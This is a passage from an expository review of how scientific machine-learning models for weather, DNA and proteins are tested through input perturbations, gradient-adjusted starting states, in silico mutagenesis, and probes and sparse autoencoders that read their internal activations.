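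Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model has encoded realistic physics, but some of the experiments support this better than others. They made the trough and the hurricane seed by calculating from ERA5 what the atmosphere typically looks like when pressure is low at a chosen point. Both therefore resembled the real beginnings of storms, and a network that only matched patterns might have continued them with typical storms. The dry hurricane may reflect a correlation in ERA5 between dry air and fading storms. Geostrophic adjustment is harder to explain this way, because outside the deep tropics ERA5 contains few states so far out of balance. The wind also turned steadily across the results of the one-, three- and six-hour networks, which share no parameters.

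Hakim and Masanam judged agreement mostly by resemblance to published studies. They did not repeat the experiments in a physics-based model, so a response with the right shape but the wrong strength could have passed. Good performance on idealised storms is also little evidence of good performance on real ones. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) examined Pangu's forecast of Hurricane Lee and found the storm too shallow, noisy and unrealistic. Tests of this kind cover only responses that theory already predicts. They make it more plausible that a forecaster would respond correctly to a new disturbance, but any new phenomenon that appeared in its output would need separate evidence.

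### Storms stronger than those in the training data

Researchers who control the training data can remove certain events from it, then test whether the forecasting network can predict them. Removing the strongest tropical cyclones everywhere tests whether the network can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones. Removing them from only one ocean tests whether it can apply what it learned from strong storms elsewhere to that ocean, and a network could pass this test even if it fails the first.

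Research led by Y. Qiang Sun in 2025 and 2026 examined both extrapolation to stronger events and transfer between regions, using "gray swans", extreme events that are possible but have no precedent in the record. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, summarises this and related work. Weather forecasters have been unable to predict unprecedented extremes, but they can "translocate", or learn from dynamically similar events in other regions. A network might do this if it had learned how certain patterns of air develop wherever they occur, but only up to the strengths in its training data. A physical law would also apply to stronger events, so transfer between regions is weaker evidence that a network has learned a law than extrapolation in strength would be.

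Newer forecasters predict cyclones well in several respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models it classes as operational outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. However, the intensities of their storms still followed the distribution in ERA5, even though their developers had fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational data. The relation between wind and pressure matched the operational data once the comparison accounted for the difference in intensities. These models therefore appear to have learned some properties of storms from ERA5 and others from the operational data. The study did not withhold strong storms from training, so it does not establish whether the models can extrapolate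 to storms stronger than those they were trained on.

### The growth of tiny errors

A forecast always starts from a slightly wrong picture of the atmosphere. In ordinary chaos, errors double at a fixed rate, about once a day for large weather systems. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 1,000 therefore keeps the forecast accurate for about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each further cut by a factor of 1,000 adds another ten days, without limit.

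Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that tiny errors in the atmosphere grow much faster than large ones, first in storm clouds and then at larger scales. Each further improvement in the starting state therefore extends the forecast by less, up to a limit of about two weeks. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Pangu with ICON, a physics-based German model. Each model ran five forecasts from slightly different versions of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and the study measured how far the forecast winds spread apart. The initial differences were either as large as the uncertainty in current weather analyses or 1,000 times smaller. With realistic differences, the two models roughly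 agreed. With the smaller ones, the spread in ICON grew explosively during the first hours, but in Pangu it only tripled in three days. The variance of the wind across the forecasts ended up about 100,000 times smaller in Pangu than in ICON.

Selz and Craig's second study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), repeated the test on six forecasters, including the probabilistic model GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of fluid flow and uses a network only for processes too small for its grid. Besides the growth rate, the study checked for other characteristics of the true butterfly effect: early errors appear where it rains, differ in pattern from ordinary forecast errors, start at small scales, grow mainly through air spreading outward from storms, and lead to a finite limit of predictability. ICON showed these characteristics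 at every resolution tested for them, but none of the six forecasters showed them all.

GraphCast's errors grew almost as fast as ICON's, and its predictability levelled off at about 15 days, compared with 12 or 13 in ICON. But the errors were spread evenly over the map instead of concentrating where it rained, so judging GraphCast by growth rate alone would have been misleading. When Selz and Craig switched from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, GraphCast's errors were about five times smaller and NeuralGCM's fast initial error growth disappeared. Much of the apparent butterfly effect was rounding error in the graphics hardware, which was larger than the perturbations under study.

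Selz and Craig held GenCast's random numbers fixed to follow one small perturbation. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues instead had four probabilistic forecasting models each generate 50 forecasts in the normal way (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, 2026). At large scales, the spread among the forecasts grew realistically. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum, so they had little chance to show rapid growth. The probabilistic version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth as much spread and never caught up.

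Chen and colleagues also examined how the models transfer wind energy between scales. In the atmosphere, the net transfer is from smaller to larger scales. AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. The hybrid did, although it had too little energy at intermediate scales. Realistic amounts of energy at each scale therefore do not guarantee realistic dynamics. All of these results, like those of Selz and Craig, come from a single starting date.

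### Why the butterfly effect is missing

Selz and Craig attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. Archived weather states differ from the real atmosphere by far more than the tiny perturbations in their experiments, so the archive contains no examples of what such small differences do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose output contains no observational error. These networks also lacked the butterfly effect, even though PlaSim has it. The team proposes that the cause is coarse-graining, the loss of small, fast processes when data are stored on a grid at intervals of hours.

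They could test this directly in Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 256 fast variables and 8 slow ones, which stand for large-scale weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different selections of the data. Networks that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Networks that received both sets of variables at every time step showed rapid growth of small initial differences, similar to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. As with the transformers that tracked orbits, the most accurate networks were not the most faithful to the underlying system.

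Pangu's networks show a similar trade-off. The 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. The one-hour network's errors grew quickly, at a rate that depended on the size of the perturbation, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. Its errors did not always grow fastest where it rained, and at the smallest scales it generated more variation than ERA5 contains.

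They also trained networks to predict the past. Friction and the spreading of heat smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so running its equations backward magnifies every small error, and the calculation soon fails. A network trained on ERA5 still recovered earlier weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a similar network running forward. The behavior these networks have learned is smoother and more reversible than the real atmosphere's.

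These results mean that a network is an unreliable guide to the limits of forecasting. Its forecasts are no less useful, because errors in today's starting states are too large for the butterfly effect to matter much. However, the tests compare the network with another model, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state.

### Adjusting the starting state

Forecasters are differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in any input would change the output. This allows researchers to search for a disturbance instead of choosing one themselves. They run a forecast, compare it with the weather that followed, and use the chain rule to work back through every step of the network. The result is the gradient, which gives for each input value the rate at which the forecast error rises as that value rises. They then move every value slightly in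 the direction that lowers the error:

new starting state = old starting state − η × gradient

The small number η sets the size of the step. If warming the air at one point would increase the error, the update cools it. After many repetitions, the forecast follows the recorded weather much more closely. Meteorologists have long done something similar with physics-based models, but doing so requires specially written linear approximations and far more computing time.

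The target can also be weather that never occurred. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes that would send Hurricane Fiona (2022) along the path of Hurricane Sandy (2012). Fiona had moved north over the Atlantic, while Sandy turned west into the United States. They found a solution in which the storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. This solution may show what the atmosphere could do, or only what the network does when a search pushes it toward a chosen result.

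### A claim that weather is predictable for a month

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used gradients to challenge the two-week limit. They took a coarse version of GraphCast and adjusted its starting state for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, a year outside its training data. They first fitted two days of weather and then extended the period three days at a time, because fitting a long forecast all at once is much harder. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and every forecast improved by at least 77%.

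For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting states over 32 days. Forecasts stayed above 0.6, the usual correlation threshold for skill, for 27.5 days, and a statistically detectable improvement lasted for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argue that because these starting states produce skilful forecasts of the real atmosphere, its large-scale weather must be predictable for at least that long. They think rapid errors at small scales may have little influence on larger ones, and the missing butterfly effect may not be a defect in the models.

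Almost all of this skill falls within the 32 days that Vonich and Hakim used as the target for fitting. They state clearly that they worked with hindsight and do not offer a way to forecast, but a close match to weather used in the fitting is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They also define the limit of predictability unusually, as the time after which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. This limit depends on the network as well as the atmosphere. If small errors grow too slowly in the network, adjustments may keep reducing the error for too long.

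Some evidence suggests that the adjustments correct real errors in ERA5. They are about as large as typical errors in weather analyses, and on average they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding only the average adjustment to the starting states reduced forecast error by 1–2% over 30 days. The average pattern, which has a physical explanation, therefore accounts for very little of the improvement. Most of it comes from adjustments specific to each date.

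The adjustments may also exploit weaknesses in GraphCast, much as small, carefully chosen changes to an image (adversarial examples) can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Vonich and Hakim's better arguments against this are that the improvements were consistent across all dates and that the average adjustment makes physical sense. They also argue that adversarial attacks are meant to increase the error, whereas their adjustments reduced it. This distinction is weak, because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also minimises an error, measured against that answer.

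A more direct check is to give the adjusted states to a different model. If the changes bring the starting state closer to the real atmosphere, another good model's forecasts should improve too. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Pangu improved about as much as GraphCast, which suggested that the adjustments had little to do with GraphCast's own errors. In the larger sample, however, Pangu improved much less. At four days, when Pangu's gain was greatest, the adjusted states reduced the squared error by 21% in Pangu and 62% in GraphCast, and some of Pangu's forecasts got worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu, which accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting times and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct the starting state and partly compensate for GraphCast's errors.

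### Changing the model instead of the weather

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then tried to separate the two. They kept the ERA5 starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast's parameters, fitting a new set for each of 36 dates in 2017. For the average forecast error over ten days, this worked almost as well as changing the weather:

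| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a separate change for each day | 87% |

Correcting the starting state fits the record about as well as correcting the model, so the improvement cannot show which one was wrong. The result in the last row may also reflect overfitting, because a model that can change every day has more freedom to match one stretch of weather.

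Next, they used Pangu as a referee. At each step, the software kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it helped only GraphCast, the software changed GraphCast's parameters instead. The results below are reductions in the error of the 500 hPa height, added up over ten days, when only the starting state is adjusted:

| Adjusted starting states | GraphCast | Pangu |
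|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

More than half of GraphCast's gain from the adjusted weather disappeared when the adjustments also had to improve Pangu's forecasts. Applying the model changes as well brought the gain back to 75%. With the original ERA5 states, however, the model changes improved first-day forecasts by 7% but made fifth-day forecasts 9% worse, so they did not work as a general correction to GraphCast.

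Even the smaller figures may overestimate the real corrections. Vonich and Hakim selected the changes by Pangu's error in the 500 hPa height and then reported Pangu's improvement on the same measure, so Pangu was no longer an independent test. Both networks also learned from ERA5 and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge the second problem and now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

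They propose testing the adjusted starting states in more models and against independent observations. A physics-based model would be especially useful because it did not learn its dynamics from ERA5. Observations that ERA5 did not use would test the states without relying on any forecaster. If the adjustments are real corrections, they should bring the winds and temperatures closer to what instruments recorded at the starting time.

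## Changing the input to DNA and protein models

Biologists can study a DNA or protein model much as meteorologists study a weather model, by changing the input and comparing the two outputs. Sequences suit this kind of experiment well because people's genomes differ in single letters, the smallest possible change, so an altered input can be as realistic as the original. Because many people carry such changes, biologists can also compare the model's response with measurements.

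### One letter at a time

The basic method is *in silico mutagenesis*. Researchers run the network on a sequence, change one letter, run it again and record

effect = f(changed) − f(original)

where f is the prediction, such as the activity of a nearby gene. Each position has three alternative letters, so a complete scan of a 12-letter sequence means 36 changes. Some results for an invented sequence might look like this:

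| Sequence | Positions changed | Prediction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTGATACCTGAC | none | 10 | |
| ATGATACCTGAC | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| TTCATACCTGAC | 3 | 9 | −1 |
| TTGATACCTCAC | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| TTCATACCTCAC | 3 and 10 | 2 | −8 |

Changing positions 3 and 10 together lowers the prediction by 8, although their separate effects add up to a drop of only 2. Each site is a backup for the other, so a scan of single letters makes both look unimportant. If the gene instead needed both sites, breaking either one would lower the prediction almost as much as breaking both, and the single effects would add up to more than the joint effect. Subtracting the sum of the single effects from the joint effect reveals both situations. Here the result is −8 − (−2), or −6, and zero would mean that the sites act independently. Testing every pair soon requires a lot of computation, because 1,000 letters allow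 3,000 single changes but about 4.5 million double ones.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of two sites that depend on each other. AlphaGenome is a Google DeepMind model that receives a million letters of DNA and predicts gene activity and thousands of other laboratory measurements. Some patients with a form of leukemia have a small insertion that switches on the cancer gene *TAL1*, 7,500 letters away. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of that spot affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. With the insertion in place, changes at two sites did. One was a new binding site for the protein MYB, which earlier research had already identified. The other was a nearby site that mattered only when the insertion was present. Its role is unknown, and its importance is a hypothesis that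 a laboratory could test.

### Gradients and their errors

A full scan of AlphaGenome's input would take three million runs. Researchers can approximate the scan in a single backward pass by computing the gradient, as they do when adjusting the starting state of a weather forecast. The software represents each DNA letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The gradient gives the rate at which the prediction changes as each number changes. Gradients are one of several ways to compute an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

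However, a DNA position can't be 1% G, and the rate for a tiny step may not hold for a complete swap. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with the protein language model ESM-2, where small steps were not enough to change the output. Larger steps showed more accurately which residues touch in the folded protein, and replacing the residue outright worked best.

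Gradients also measure sensitivity rather than contribution. Suppose a prediction equals 3x + 2y, with x = 0 and y = 5. The gradient is larger for x, but x contributes nothing to this prediction and y contributes all 10. For *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), Mamalakis and colleagues designed artificial climate-like data to measure such errors. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the true contribution of every input is known. They concluded that plain gradients, and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, may be suitable for estimating sensitivity but are not equivalent to attribution.

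A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), used images of simple shapes to test whether attribution methods also get the sign right (whether a pattern pushed the answer toward a category or away from it). The network classified slightly over 99% of the test images correctly. High accuracy matters here because a badly trained network's attribution scores could be wrong even if the attribution method worked perfectly. But the contributions in this benchmark add up, so it has no backup sites or sites that need each other, and a method could do well on it and still mislead on DNA.

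An easier check doesn't require a known answer. Researchers replace the trained parameters with random numbers and compute the attributions again. If the same letters still stand out, the scores can't reflect anything the network learned. Passing this check shows only that training made some difference to the scores.

### From scores to motifs

Proteins called transcription factors turn genes up or down by binding to short DNA patterns, or motifs. BPNet, which Žiga Avsec and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts from DNA alone where such a protein binds. In the version that the software toolkit *Tangermeme* uses, the network receives 2,114 letters of DNA. It predicts how many DNA fragments a binding experiment would recover, which measures the strength of the binding, and how those fragments are distributed over the individual letters.

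*Genome-wide identification and characterization of DNA enhancers* describes the usual way of extracting motifs from BPNet, which uses two programs. The first, DeepLIFT, works backward from the network's last layer and gives every letter a contribution score. The second, TF-MoDISco, collects the stretches with high scores, groups similar ones, and aligns each group to form a motif. This is extraction in the full sense because a biologist can then search any genome for the motif without running the network.

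Motif extraction already works on a large scale. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a public database of binding motifs, trained BPNet models on human binding experiments and extracted motifs for 240 transcription factors. Its curators kept only patterns that test-tube evidence supported. This filter makes the collection reliable but favours motifs that other methods could have confirmed. *ChromBPNet*, a related model of how accessible DNA is to proteins, produced a list of 41 to 60 motifs for each of five human cell lines, including motifs of proteins that biologists already associated with those cell types.

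BPNet can also suggest which proteins bind together. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, a BPNet trained on five proteins in mouse stem cells suggested combined motifs. The finding is physically plausible because one of the five proteins, YAP1, binds DNA by attaching to another, TEAD4.

The motifs extracted from a network depend on the network and its training data. *Genome-wide identification and characterization of DNA enhancers* extracted 47 motifs from BPNet and 56 from its own network on the same data. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compared two related models of immune cells on 1,082 sequences that the newer one predicted better. The older model missed many clear motifs or found only parts of them, and 23 groups of motifs were significantly more common in the newer model's attributions.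 In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, a network trained on protein binding recovered the motif of the protein Nanog, but one trained on DNA accessibility in the same cells did not. Failing to extract a motif is therefore weak evidence that the cell does not use it.

### Predicting differences between people

Networks such as Enformer learn to predict gene activity from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. Their training data contain thousands of genes but only one version of each. In 2023, two groups tested whether these networks could predict how a gene's activity differs between people.

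Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, inserted the single-letter variants of 421 people into the reference sequence around 3,259 genes. Every gene had nearby variants statistically linked to its activity, so some of the differences between people should have been predictable. They ran four models on the personal sequences and compared the predictions with measurements from the same people's cells. Enformer's average rank correlation across genes within one person was 0.55, but the correlations across people for a single gene centred near zero for all four models. Linear models trained separately for each gene did much better.

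The high correlation between genes is also less impressive than it looks. *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* (Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that it comes largely from separating genes that are on from genes that are off.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, ran Enformer on the genomes of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene activity in their brain tissue. The mean correlation across 6,825 genes was 0.01, but many individual correlations were far from zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 598 genes, and for 195 of those (33%) it was negative, meaning that Enformer tended to predict higher activity in people who had lower activity. Random guessing would get half the directions wrong, so Enformer does somewhat better than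 chance on these 598 genes, but its prediction for any one gene is unsafe to use.

Sasse and colleagues then used in silico mutagenesis to find the cause. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants determined how Enformer's predictions differed between people. In the genes where Enformer predicted the wrong direction, nearly all of these variants had the opposite effect in the population to the one it predicted. Most did not lie in any coherent motif. For the gene *DDX11*, by contrast, the correlation was 0.85, and Enformer relied on the same single variant that an independent statistical analysis had identified as the cause. In both cases, in silico mutagenesis correctly showed what the network was doing, and the errors came from what the network had learned.

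Huang and colleagues found that the four models agreed more on how strongly a gene's predictions correlated with its activity than on whether the correlation was positive or negative. They conclude that the networks can identify where important variants are but have difficulty predicting whether a variant raises or lowers activity. A map of important DNA letters drawn from such a network could therefore be largely correct about their location even when the network predicts their effects in the wrong direction.

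### AlphaGenome and training on personal genomes

AlphaGenome is better at predicting whether a variant increases or decreases gene activity. Avsec and colleagues tested it on variants that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes of differences in gene activity. Its AUROC for direction was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the best earlier model. At a cutoff where 90% of the predicted directions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi covered 19%. Part of the gain comes from an extra stage of training, in which the final network learns to reproduce the predictions of earlier copies on randomly mutated sequences. Without the mutations, its score on direction fell by 0.06. This stage adds no new measurements, so it probably makes the network respond more consistently to small changes rather than teaching it new biology.

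These tests cover one variant at a time. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested whole personal sequences, using 300 genes in up to 50 tissues from a database of 953 people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured activity in 72% of the 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, compared with 45% for Enformer. For one gene, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. The evidence is weaker than the number of combinations suggests, because a network that predicts a gene poorly in one tissue will often predict it poorly in others. Enformer also does not predict these tissues directly, so Shen had to train an extra layer for it. AlphaGenome still predicted less accurately than simple models trained on personal data.

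Li, Luo and Huang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*. AlphaGenome was the best of the models trained only on the reference genome, but its correlations were modest. They passed the significance test for 64 of 200 genes, and about 20 would have passed by chance.

An obvious remedy is to train on many people's genomes together with their measured gene activity. Li and colleagues did this with 50 people, using internal representations from several DNA models. For genes included in the training, their best version reached a mean correlation of 0.194 in new people. For genes left out, the correlation stayed near zero, even with 250 people. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* continued Enformer's training on blood samples from 670 people and found the same gap between trained genes in new people and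 genes left out of training.

*BEND 2.0* (2026) found this pattern with linear models fitted directly to the letters. It compared each model with a control that shuffled whole genomes among people of the same population. The correct DNA improved the correlation by up to 0.062 for familiar genes and by practically nothing for new regions. A linear model cannot recognise a motif in a new place, so its failure is expected. The failure of the large networks is more informative, because their design is supposed to let them recognise motifs wherever they occur. It suggests that the extra training mainly taught them which variants go with high activity at particular genes, which the linear models also learn.

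Li and colleagues also gave their network a measurement of how accessible each person's DNA was. The mean correlation for new genes rose from −0.003 to 0.129. But adding up the accessibility signal around each gene, without a network, gave 0.140, so most of the improvement came from the measurement.

Training on personal genomes may still help with other tasks. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, report that it makes networks better at predicting the effects of variants, and that the benefit remains after further training on new cell types and experiments. The networks may therefore be learning something general from personal genomes, though not yet enough to predict gene activity.

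### How one residue affects the others

Proteins need a different version of the letter-changing experiment, because a protein language model predicts the residues themselves. Zhang and colleagues change each residue in turn to each of the 20 amino acids and record how the scores for every amino acid shift at every position:

J(i, a, j, b) = score for b at position j when position i holds a − the same score for the original protein

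The result is called the categorical Jacobian. Computing it for a protein of 100 residues requires 2,000 altered sequences and produces four million numbers. Each pair of positions has a 20 × 20 block of these numbers, and reducing each block to one number gives a map of how strongly the positions depend on each other.

This map resembles the folded protein because of evolution. When two residues touch, a change in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so the two positions vary together among related proteins. Biologists have long calculated this co-variation from aligned sequences of related proteins to predict which residues touch. For each of 1,431 proteins, Zhang and colleagues took each method's strongest predicted contacts between distant parts of the chain, keeping half as many contacts as the protein has residues. Of these predictions, 67% were correct for a standard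 linear model of co-variation, 80% for the Jacobian of ESM-2, and 87% for an add-on to ESM-2 trained on known contacts. ESM-2 therefore contains information about structure even though it was trained only on sequences.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 stores this information as many small pairs of motifs that tend to touch, rather than having learned the physics of folding or stored a separate description of each protein family.

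Their evidence against the model having learned physics comes from isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that sometimes lack part of a folded unit. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices. ESMFold, which builds structures from ESM-2, placed the remaining atoms within 0.81 Å (ångströms, ten-billionths of a metre) of their positions in the complete protein. This prediction leaves several water-repelling residues exposed where the missing helices would be, which is an unlikely arrangement. Many of the 18 isoforms they examined gave similar results. AlphaFold2, which takes aligned sequences as input, made the same error, so the error is not specific to language models.

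To separate the two remaining explanations, the researchers hid all of a protein from ESM-2 except two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded structure. They then revealed more residues, either next to the segments or scattered at random. If the network were identifying the whole family, scattered residues should have helped about as much as neighbouring ones. Neighbouring residues were roughly three times as effective, and about 16 on each side of the segments were enough to restore half of the contacts between nearby segments. The contacts often appeared suddenly. In one bacterial protein, the network predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible on each side, but predicted the complete contact with 14. This looks more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating a fold.

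Residues vary together because they have to fit, so ESM-2's store of compatible motifs still records some of the consequences of physics. This store works for proteins similar to those that evolution has kept, but becomes unreliable for sequences such as the isoforms. The experiments concern ESM-2, and the method may not carry over easily to other molecules. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* found the categorical Jacobian noisy in RNA models and proposed a different way of disturbing them. The ESM-2 experiments also do not show how the network represents a motif internally, which researchers study with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

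### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer structure predictors model a protein and a small molecule, or ligand, together. AlphaFold3 puts the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in about 81% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93% when it is also given the location of the binding site. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such models are accurate because they have learned the forces between atoms. They altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer bind.

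Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP. In three separate tests, they replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP. The first test used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still tended to place ATP in the original pocket, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

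CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that none of the models had trained on, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the models placed the inhibitor almost correctly in the original protein and hardly moved it in any altered version. AlphaFold3 showed the same tendency across a set of 285 complexes. Among those with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the original proteins and in 42% to 52% of the altered ones, depending on the alteration. So it responds to the changes in some cases, but far less often than it should.

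To check what should happen, the group ran physics simulations of the CDK2 complexes and of glucose bound to another enzyme:

| System | Probability that the ligand stays bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 0.61 |
| Contact residues replaced by glycine | 0.42 |
| Replaced by phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Replaced by dissimilar residues | 0.00 |
| Glucose, unaltered | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group added | 0.81 |
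| Glucose with two methyl groups added | 0.06 |

The simulations weaken one of the three tests. ATP still binds nearly half the time with glycine in the pocket, so a predictor that leaves it there is not clearly wrong. The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue versions are much better evidence. The glucose results also change the ranking of the models. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after one methyl group was added, and Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response. But according to their own simulation, the glucose should usually have stayed, so Chai-1 may just be oversensitive to this change.

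Masters and colleagues partly defend the predictors. Most of them also take aligned sequences of related proteins and known structures as input. Changing a few residues is unlikely to change which relatives a database search returns, so much of the input still describes an intact binding site. On this explanation, that information outweighs the altered residues. The failure would then be partly due to the input, but a model that calculated forces from the atoms it was given would not make this error.

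These programs always return a structure containing the ligand and cannot indicate that it does not bind, so showing a complex should not count against them. But this limitation does not account for where they placed the ligand, since they could have put it anywhere on the surface, or for their high confidence in overlapping atoms.

Another reply is that a predictor can be useful without having learned physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold2 structures had looked inferior for drug discovery when researchers judged them against known complexes, but performed about as well as experimental structures in searches for new ligands. However, those searches used separate docking software with physics-inspired scoring to judge how well the ligands fit.

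For programs that place the ligand themselves, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data. A researcher may therefore get a good prediction for a familiar kind of complex, but has little reason to trust a prediction for a binding site unlike any in the training data.

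## Reading internal activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

Changing a forecasting model's input shows how the input affects the output, but gives little information about the steps in between. To study those steps, researchers record the network's activations as it runs and search them for quantities they recognise.

### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run the forecaster on many inputs, save the activations of one layer, and pair each set with a value they already know, such as whether a cyclone was present at that place and time. They then fit a simple model that predicts the known value from the activations. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually a logistic regression. With GraphCast's 512 activations per mesh point, it would be

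probability of a cyclone = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅₁₂v₅₁₂ + c)

Here v₁ to v₅₁₂ are the activations, fitting determines the weights w and the constant c, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence that the forecaster had computed it.

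A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what its user thought to look for, as in the orbit experiments. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit at the first stage because they learn from the activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Searching for concepts without labels by checking which inputs most strongly activate each neuron often fails, because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few concepts are present at once.

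Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents cyclones by the direction (1, 0), sea ice by (0, 1) and rainforest by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to cyclones and rainforest, and the second to sea ice and rainforest. Activations of (1.2, 1.6) could mean a cyclone of strength 1.2 and sea ice of strength 1.6, or just rainforest of strength 2. The second interpretation is sparser because it uses one concept instead of two, and it is more likely to be right if two concepts rarely occur together.

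A sparse autoencoder makes this choice in three steps:

1. Encoding gives every direction in the dictionary a score. If the encoder multiplies the activations by each direction and adds up the results, the scores here are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.
2. The autoencoder keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero. With *k* = 1, only rainforest remains.
3. Decoding multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds the results. Here 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (1.2, 1.6) exactly.

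For a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance, and training has to find them. The general form is

α = TopK(W_enc(v − b)), v̂ = W_dec α + b

where v holds the original activations, α the feature strengths and v̂ the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the directions, W_enc computes the scores, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all three to reduce the squared difference between v and v̂. A feature that never ranks among the *k* largest would receive no correction and stay useless, so researchers often add a second, smaller penalty that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

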